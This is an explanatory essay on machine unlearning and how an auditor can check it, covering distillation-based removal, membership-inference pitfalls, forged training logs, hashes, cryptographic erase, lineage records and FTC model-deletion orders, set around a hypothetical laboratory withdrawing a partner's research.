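Distillation can also help remove knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English alone. To try to remove the Korean, they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the reference model's on both English and Korean text. With a little further training on Korean, the fine-tuned model recovered the language much faster than the reference model learned it. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

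A laboratory rarely has such a reference model, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment using approximate unlearning instead. They used gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU to suppress Korean, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised one of the same size. The new model relearned Korean far more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as one trained on filtered data. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract.

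The result depended on how well the first step had worked. After entropy maximisation, the arithmetic model still solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and only 1.3% of the other problems. After RMU, it solved 62% and 6.8% respectively, and distillation helped less.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation:

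θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80% as much computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

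These results are compatible with the evidence that student models learn private information from their teachers. Distillation trains a student to copy its teacher's outputs on the training inputs, so the student cannot learn knowledge that does not affect those outputs. Zhang and colleagues used teachers that still responded differently because of their private data, and the students learned some of those differences. Lee and colleagues first trained theirs to give uninformative predictions on Korean. The remaining knowledge of Korean was in the weights, which the new model did not receive.

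A membership test checks for slight shifts in probability caused by particular examples, while a relearning test measures how quickly a whole skill returns. A student could therefore relearn Korean as slowly as a model that had never trained on it and still fail a membership test on some of the Korean passages. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because outputs can carry traces of a trait they seem unrelated to.

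For the laboratory's assistant, the main question is whether the optimiser adapter was loaded when the teacher produced its outputs. If only a clean base model was running, and nobody used the joint research to choose the prompts, the optimiser documents could not have influenced the student. If the adapter was loaded, the teacher's outputs reflected the knowledge that the laboratory later had to withdraw.

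Unlearning followed by distillation is more useful for a single model trained on all the compartments, or for a contaminated base model. It should remove knowledge more durably than approximate unlearning alone, but the removal is not exact. The student still learns from a model that trained on the joint research, and nobody can bound how much of that research passes through the model's outputs.

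### Keeping the next base model clean

Deleting the optimiser adapter does not remove the joint research's influence from a new base model trained on answers produced with that adapter loaded. Every adapter the laboratory trains on that base also depends on the joint research. Exact removal then requires the same retraining as for stray documents in the base.

*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) shows how to limit this retraining if a developer plans for it. Sharding, as in SISA, does not help with distillation if every student model learns from the combined predictions of all the teacher models, because removing one record changes those predictions and every student must then be retrained from scratch.

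The PURGE method assigns each teacher model to only one student model. If a student has several teachers, it learns from the first on one chunk of its data, from the average of the first two on the next chunk, and so on. The system saves the student's weights after each chunk. When someone withdraws a record that the third teacher used, the student goes back to the weights saved before the third chunk and retrains from there.

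With N student models, c teachers for each, and r slices of data in every chunk, the student side is faster to retrain than under ordinary SISA by a factor of:

N × (6c²r + 6c)/(4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

For 32 teachers and eight students, c is 4, and with one slice per chunk the formula gives a speedup of about 10.7. With 32 students, one for each teacher, it gives 32. Quan and colleagues measured speedups close to these predictions on a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy with 32 students was 97.16%, compared with 97.08% for ordinary SISA. They tested only small image classifiers, and on the hardest dataset the teachers classified only 30.5% of images correctly, so the method is unproven for language models.

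The compartment system allows an even simpler arrangement, in which the laboratory uses outputs produced with the optimiser adapter only to train the next optimiser adapter, on a new base model that has not trained on any adapter's outputs. If the partnership ends, the laboratory deletes both adapters and doesn't need to retrain anything else. An answer produced with the pipeline and optimiser adapters loaded together depends on both compartments, so the laboratory can use it to train only an adapter that it would delete when either compartment is withdrawn.

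To follow this rule, the assistant has to save the names of the loaded adapters with every output, and a lineage record has to carry those names through to summaries and later training sets. Sorting outputs by loaded adapter is safer than sorting by subject, because a subject classifier would miss the bare 0.00029 in a settings file. However, the new base model then cannot learn from the research conversations in which staff used the compartments, and those may be the most valuable ones.

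People can still break the chain by copying results by hand. An engineer who read the answer last spring may have typed 0.00029 into a report, and no software would attach the adapter's name to it. The laboratory can search new training text for the partner's figures, but otherwise it has to rely on staff to say where their numbers came from.

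## Can an auditor confirm that the knowledge is gone?

Suppose the contract lets the former partner send an auditor to check that the laboratory has stopped using the joint optimiser research. The auditor can gather behavioural evidence by questioning and measuring the models the laboratory still runs. The auditor can also examine process evidence, which includes records of what went into each model and what staff destroyed, and anything that lets an outsider check those records. Checking approximate unlearning depends mostly on behavioural evidence, because the model that trained on the secret is still in use, while checking adapter deletion can depend mostly on process evidence.

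### Testing what the model still remembers

The usual behavioural test is membership inference, which looks for signs of particular training texts in a model's predictions. The auditor scores the optimiser memos and a comparison group of documents that the model never trained on, then computes the AUC. Developers often take an AUC near 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten. The scores separate the two groups as clearly when the AUC is near 0 as when it is near 1.

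Gulati and Wunder tested this reading on models whose training history they knew. They paired two benchmarks, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books), with two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each pair, they fine-tuned one adapter on 1,000 records and another in the same way on 800 of them, which served as the retrained reference for removing the other 200. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

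Gulati and Wunder's score divides a record's loss under the fine-tuned model by its loss under the base model, to adjust for some texts being harder to predict than others. The retrained models were fine-tuned without the 200 removed records, so a sound test should give an AUC near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder accepted values from 0.45 to 0.55.

| Benchmark | AUC after exact retraining, Llama | AUC after exact retraining, Qwen |
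|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, the test would have wrongly indicated that a laboratory had broken its promise to remove the records. The benchmark groups books by whether they were probably in the base model's original training data, and the two groups come from different collections. The 200 removed records came from the same collection as the 800 that stayed, while the comparison records came from the other. Fine-tuning on the 800 probably made the model better at similar books, including the 200 left out of fine-tuning.

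When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison group with unused records from the same collection, the AUC for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure and tried it on only that pair, so it supports their explanation for that case but doesn't show that BookMIA always misleads. Passage length may also have contributed, because every BookMIA passage reached the 512-token limit and almost no ArxivMIA passage did. A check on the base models before fine-tuning gave about 0.46 on both benchmarks, so it did not reveal the problem.

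The laboratory's auditor could easily make the same mistake. If the comparison group were published papers on optimisers, an assistant with the pipeline adapter loaded would predict the laboratory's own memos better because it had learned the house style. Optimiser memos from the same team, none of them used in training, would be a fairer comparison. The auditor should also run the test on a model known to have trained on the remaining compartments but never on the joint research. If the test flags the memos for that model, the comparison group is wrong.

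### Passing every check on the same model

Even a sound membership test is easy to pass by damaging the model, because a broken model predicts everything badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore also measured how far unlearning moved the model's loss towards that of the retrained reference:

shift(P) = (L_unlearned(P) − L_original(P)) / (L_retrained(F) − L_original(F))

Here L is the average loss, F is the forget set, and P is either the forget set or the retain set. An unlearned model passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

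- Its membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retain set.
- Its perplexity rises by no more than 10% on the retained records and on separate test records.
- The unlearning run finishes without a numerical failure.

Suppose the loss on the optimiser memos is 2.0 for the original model and 2.4 for the retrained reference. The unlearned model's loss on the memos must then be at least 2.2, and its loss on the retained documents may change by at most 0.08.

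Control runs measured how much the shift varies without any removal. Repeating the original fine-tuning with a new seed changed it by less than 0.01. A routine update on 200 new records changed it by 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA. Routine updates can therefore look a little like forgetting, so the auditor should measure the model before anyone updates it again.

Gulati and Wunder judged the approximate methods on ArxivMIA with Llama, where the membership test had proved sound. Exact retraining passed every check with all three seeds. They then tried several settings of three approximate methods, with at most 100 training updates each:

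- **GA+GD** alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- **NPO-RT** combines negative preference optimisation, whose push fades as forgetting proceeds, with training on the retain set.
- **SCRUB** trains a copy of the model to match the original on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set.

No setting of any method passed. Weak GA+GD settings changed the model too little, and strong ones damaged it. At four of the seven strengths in one series, the average membership AUC was within the accepted range, so those models would have passed if membership had been the only test. But their perplexity on the retained records had risen by factors of between 13 and 49 million.

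Averages can also hide an individual model's failures. At one intermediate GA+GD setting, the averages over three seeds met the limits for shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The auditor should therefore test the model that the laboratory runs rather than rely on averages over several models.

These results come from rank-16 adapters and short unlearning runs on two families of small models, so they do not show that the three methods always fail. The retrained reference was also trained for 150 steps and the original for 186, so the two differed in more than the removed records. Passing the audit would not prove that the knowledge is gone either. Gulati and Wunder note that a chance-level score does not rule out stronger attacks, and relearning tests have recovered knowledge that ordinary questions missed.

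### Traces of the deletion itself

A model may no longer show signs of having been trained on a record, but comparing the model before and after the removal may still reveal which records were deleted. Gulati and Wunder call the first property current membership and the second deletion history. Exact retraining can remove evidence of current membership while leaving deletion history easy to detect.

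One method ranked records by how much their loss rose from the original model to the retrained one. This method and one that also used gradients were the best at telling deleted records from retained ones, with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999. The loss-based method needs only the two models and took about 0.067 seconds per record on one GPU.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when deletions are rare. Suppose it finds 98% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If there are 100 undeleted records for each deleted one, about half the records it flags will be wrong. Gulati and Wunder estimated that, at this 100-to-1 ratio, between 36.5% and 79.3% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would have been deleted.

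The laboratory's auditor can use deletion history to check that the destroyed file was the right one. A careless or dishonest laboratory could destroy an empty adapter labelled "optimiser" and keep the real one. The auditor can load the adapter, confirm that the loss on the joint memos is much lower than the base model's, and record the numbers. The comparison needs the adapter's weights, so the auditor has to make it before staff destroy them.

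The same comparison can also leak information. If the laboratory retrains an adapter to remove a few documents, an insider with both versions and a set of candidate documents could work out which ones the partner withdrew.

### Why the final weights cannot prove it

Bourtoule and colleagues observed that models trained on different data can have the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a model's owner could exploit this to claim a removal that never took place.

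Training usually processes examples in batches and updates the weights using the average of each batch's gradients. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains two examples with gradients of 3 and 5. The average is 4. A batch with gradients of 2 and 6 has the same average and produces the same update. Someone who sees only the weights before and after the step cannot tell which batch the owner used.

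An auditor might ask for a training log that lists the saved weights and the batch used at every step, then repeat each step and check that it leads to the next set of saved weights. Researchers had proposed such logs to settle disputes over who trained a model, because a thief has only the final weights and cannot easily invent the whole history. But an owner who wants to fake a removal already has the history and only has to replace the batches that contained the removed record with others that give nearly the same update.

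The auditor has to allow a small error at each step because different hardware rounds differently, and this tolerance makes the forgery possible. Thudi and colleagues call it forging. If examples come at random from the same source, the chance that a batch's average update is more than ε from the overall average is at most:

σ²/(bε²)

Here σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary, and b is the batch size. With σ² at 1 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batch updates that are both within ε of the overall average are at most 2ε apart, so large batches are easier to replace.

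One test of forging used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used a chosen image, the researchers sampled many batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the absolute distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones was about one millionth. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the training images, the distance was still below 0.0001. A model's owner could therefore claim to have removed most of the training set without changing any weights.

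The experiment shows that forging works on one small classifier, and Thudi and colleagues say that stricter log checks might catch this version. Their general conclusion does not depend on the attack being practical for a large language model. An auditor cannot determine what happened from the weights or a list of steps, so an audit has to establish that the owner followed a particular procedure.

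This also limits what a comparison with the retrained reference can prove. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes a condition of statistical independence that a tester can check on a model's outputs. Together with a limit on lost performance, the condition implies a form of approximate unlearning. It would help an auditor who cares about what the assistant can reveal. However, the partner's contract forbids the laboratory to use the research, and a model trained on the research can still satisfy a condition on its outputs.

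### What a separate adapter lets an auditor check

Deleting an adapter is a short procedure that leaves the base weights alone, so an auditor can check most of it with hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string. Changing one weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. If the laboratory gives an outside party the hash of its base model, anyone can later confirm that the model in use is the same file.

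The date of the deposit matters as much as the match. If the laboratory deposited the hash before the partnership began, the joint documents did not yet exist and cannot have influenced those weights, whatever the training log contains. Forging the log does not help a dishonest laboratory, because it cannot change what it deposited. The auditor doesn't need to understand the base model or repeat its training.

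The hash must belong to the file that the serving machines load. Converting the weights to a lower precision changes the hash, so the laboratory should let the auditor repeat the conversion from the deposited file. The auditor can also send the assistant some prompts and compare its next-token probabilities with those from a freshly installed copy of the base model. A difference larger than rounding error suggests that the machines are still using an adapter, a merged copy or an old cache.

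This advantage ends when the laboratory replaces its base model. If it trains the new one after the partnership begins, an early hash can no longer show that the joint documents were left out, and the auditor has to rely on a log of a very large training run, which could be forged. Searching the training text would miss paraphrases, and the laboratory chooses which text to hand over.

The remaining adapters need a separate check, because the laboratory trained them while it had the joint documents. They are small enough that repeating their training is practical. Before each run, the laboratory can deposit hashes of the document list, the training program and the random seed that fixes the order of the batches, so that it cannot choose convenient batches afterwards. The auditor then repeats the whole run on the same kind of hardware and software and compares the result with the adapter in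 use.

A matching result shows that the listed documents and seed produce this adapter, but not that the documents were free of the joint research. For example, someone could have copied the winning learning rate into a pipeline memo before the deposit. Somebody has to read the memos to check. The laboratory may not want its former partner to do so, but an independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could.

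### Destroying the adapter and its key

Deleting a file usually removes only the system's reference to it and leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives advice from NIST, the US standards agency, on making stored data unrecoverable. Its July 2025 public draft warns that even overwriting can miss data on flash drives. These drives keep spare cells and move data to spread wear, so ordinary write commands cannot reach every place where a file has been.

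In cryptographic erase, the owner of encrypted data destroys the encryption key and leaves the scrambled data in place. This usually takes a fraction of a second. In cloud storage it may be the only practical method, because customers cannot access the physical disks. It also suits removing one compartment among several, since the owner can encrypt different data on the same device with different keys.

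Cryptographic erase works only if the owner prepared for it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it if sensitive data reached the device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it did. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by someone else for safekeeping. Chandramouli and Hibbard are wary of encryption software that keeps its keys in ordinary files, and recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the organisation is sure it has destroyed all the keys.

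The final version, published in September 2025, adds guidelines on destroying keys and on when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the storage device (NIST, 2025). A laboratory that keeps its keys in a central key service would need to follow the guidelines on external keys.

The laboratory should therefore give each compartment its own key and encrypt the adapter before first writing it to disk. If it does this for every file that depends on the optimiser documents, destroying one key also makes backups unreadable, including any that staff have forgotten. It could encrypt a merged copy that contains two adapters with each compartment's key in turn, so that destroying either key makes the copy unreadable.

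An auditor can easily miss training checkpoints. Common training algorithms keep two running averages of past gradients for each weight they adjust, and training programs regularly save these with the weights so that an interrupted run can resume. For an adapter matrix pair with 131,072 numbers, each checkpoint would hold another 262,144. All of these numbers depend on the joint documents. Engineers often save checkpoints on fast temporary disks that the backup and encryption rules don't cover, so the auditor should check the directories named in the training scripts.

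The auditor can confirm that the key service no longer lists the key, read the record of the key's destruction, and try to open an encrypted backup. A failed attempt shows that the service will not supply the key, but it does not rule out an earlier export. The auditor should also compare how often the service released the key with how often the serving machines recorded loading the adapter. If the service released it 412 times and the machines recorded 410 loads, the two extra releases need an explanation.

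### Following the lineage record

An adequate lineage record has an entry for every model, adapter, merge, training set and saved collection of outputs. Each entry gives the hashes of the item and its inputs, the training program and seed, the adapters loaded at the time, the storage locations and the encryption key. The auditor searches for every entry that lists the hashes of the optimiser documents as inputs, then repeats the search with the hashes of the items found until no new entries turn up. This produces a list of descendants to examine.

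Staff should not be able to edit the record unnoticed. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that changing or removing one makes all the later hashes wrong. The laboratory can deposit the newest hash with an outside party every week so that it cannot later rewrite the whole chain unnoticed.

Xu and colleagues give rules for reporting gaps. A removal fails if an inspection fails, and the claim of removal is unsupported if nobody carries out a required check. An operator should list places it knows about but cannot inspect as untested, and report unknown lineage separately. The rules also require tests after later updates, because an agent or a copied index can restore removed information.

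The table below covers a hypothetical audit of the laboratory six months after the partnership ends. "Exact" means the record supports a complete removal, "approximate" means the laboratory has reduced the research's influence but cannot show that none remains, and "unresolved" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Artefact | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its hash matches the deposit made before the partnership | Exact |
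| Optimiser adapter, backups and training checkpoints | Staff encrypted every recorded file before storage and destroyed all recorded copies of the key | Exact |
| Merged copies on the serving machines | The program logged each merge, and staff deleted the copies and restarted the machines | Exact |
| Architecture adapter | Repeating the training from the logged documents and seed gives the same file | Exact |
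| Pipeline adapter | The old one used documents chosen with the optimiser adapter's help, so staff filtered the documents again and retrained it | Exact |
| Adapter selector | Staff refitted it on the two remaining compartments | Exact |
| Separate coding model | It trained on a code repository containing the partner's settings, and staff then used approximate unlearning | Approximate |
| Small assistant trained on saved chats | Nobody recorded which adapters were loaded during the chats | Unresolved |
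| Production training script | Staff changed the learning rate, but no record explains where the new value came from | Unresolved |
| Backup at an outside supplier | Staff sent it before encryption began, and the supplier reports that it has deleted it | Unresolved |

The verdicts depend on what the laboratory recorded, and better behavioural scores would not change most of them. Even if the coding model passed every membership and relearning test, its verdict would still be approximate, because the laboratory recorded that it trained on the settings. The small assistant might never have trained on any answers about optimisers, but without the adapter names, the laboratory can make the assistant's verdict exact only by retraining it on outputs with a known history.

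Behavioural tests are most useful for finding mistakes in the record. If the base model gives the partner's unpublished learning rate far more often than a model of similar ability trained before the partnership, the auditor should look for an unrecorded path, even if the hashes match. The partner might have shared the result earlier than the contract suggests, or the laboratory might have deposited the wrong hash. A failed test can overturn an exact verdict, but a passed test adds only some confidence to it.

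### Copies that nobody recorded

A log covers only the systems that write to it. If an engineer copied the optimiser adapter to a personal drive with a program that keeps no log, the auditor would find no record of the copy. Copying a 170-megabyte adapter takes seconds, and a search of every machine the laboratory owns would not include the drive. The auditor can establish that the recorded copies are gone and that the records are consistent, but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

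Attested hardware can make unrecorded copies harder to create. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators cannot read. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature to learn which program is running.

The laboratory could set its key service to release the optimiser key only to machines that prove they are running an approved program. If that program can answer questions but cannot save, merge or send out the adapter, then copying the weights would require breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in the program. Training must also happen in the protected area, or an engineer could copy the adapter before encryption.

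Attested training could also answer part of the objection about forged logs. The processor could sign a statement that a particular program produced the adapter from a particular base model and set of documents, with the model, documents and adapter all identified by their hashes. An owner could not swap the batches afterwards without invalidating the statement. Thudi and colleagues name verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a particular computation took place, as a promising way to audit unlearning. Attestation offers similar assurance but requires trusting the chip's maker.

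The signed statement covers only that run. The laboratory could train a second adapter on the same documents on ordinary machines, and no signed statement would cover it. Staff could also ask the protected assistant thousands of questions and train another model on the answers. Attestation therefore narrows the search for copies of the weights, but the auditor still needs the records of documents and outputs.

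### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have already required companies to destroy models, mainly in cases about personal data. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica over data from Facebook users. The commission ordered the deletion of algorithms or equations "that originated, in whole or in part, from" the illegally collected data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

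The commission went into more detail in its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it developed from users' photos. Mintz reports that the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data and gave the company ninety days to destroy them.

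Then-commissioner Rohit Chopra called this a course correction. Biometric Update reported that earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep face recognition algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data.

An order worded like Everalbum's would be hard to satisfy with approximate unlearning, because a model that passes a forgetting test was still developed partly with the forbidden data. Under the same wording, the laboratory could destroy the optimiser adapter and keep the base model if its records showed that the joint research had played no part in developing the base. Keeping the pipeline adapter would be more doubtful. Staff used the optimiser adapter to choose the pipeline adapter's documents, so a court might decide that the pipeline adapter was partly a product of the data.

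A more recent case shows that a deletion may come with little evidence. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the data.

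Nine days later, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the three million photos. The evidence Reuters describes therefore consists of the company's own statements. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Without a list of models, an outsider cannot tell whether the deletion included later models built on the originals. This gap is serious because twelve years passed between the data transfer and the deletion.

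The FTC may also use this remedy less often. Law360 reported that on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available and that a remedy has to solve the problem at hand.

The laboratory's partner can use a private contract to ask for stronger proof than a company's certificate. It could require a hash of the base model before sharing any research, a separate encryption key for the joint compartment, and access to the lineage record when the partnership ends. These terms have to be in place from the start, because the laboratory cannot later backdate a hash or encrypt a backup that it has already sent away.
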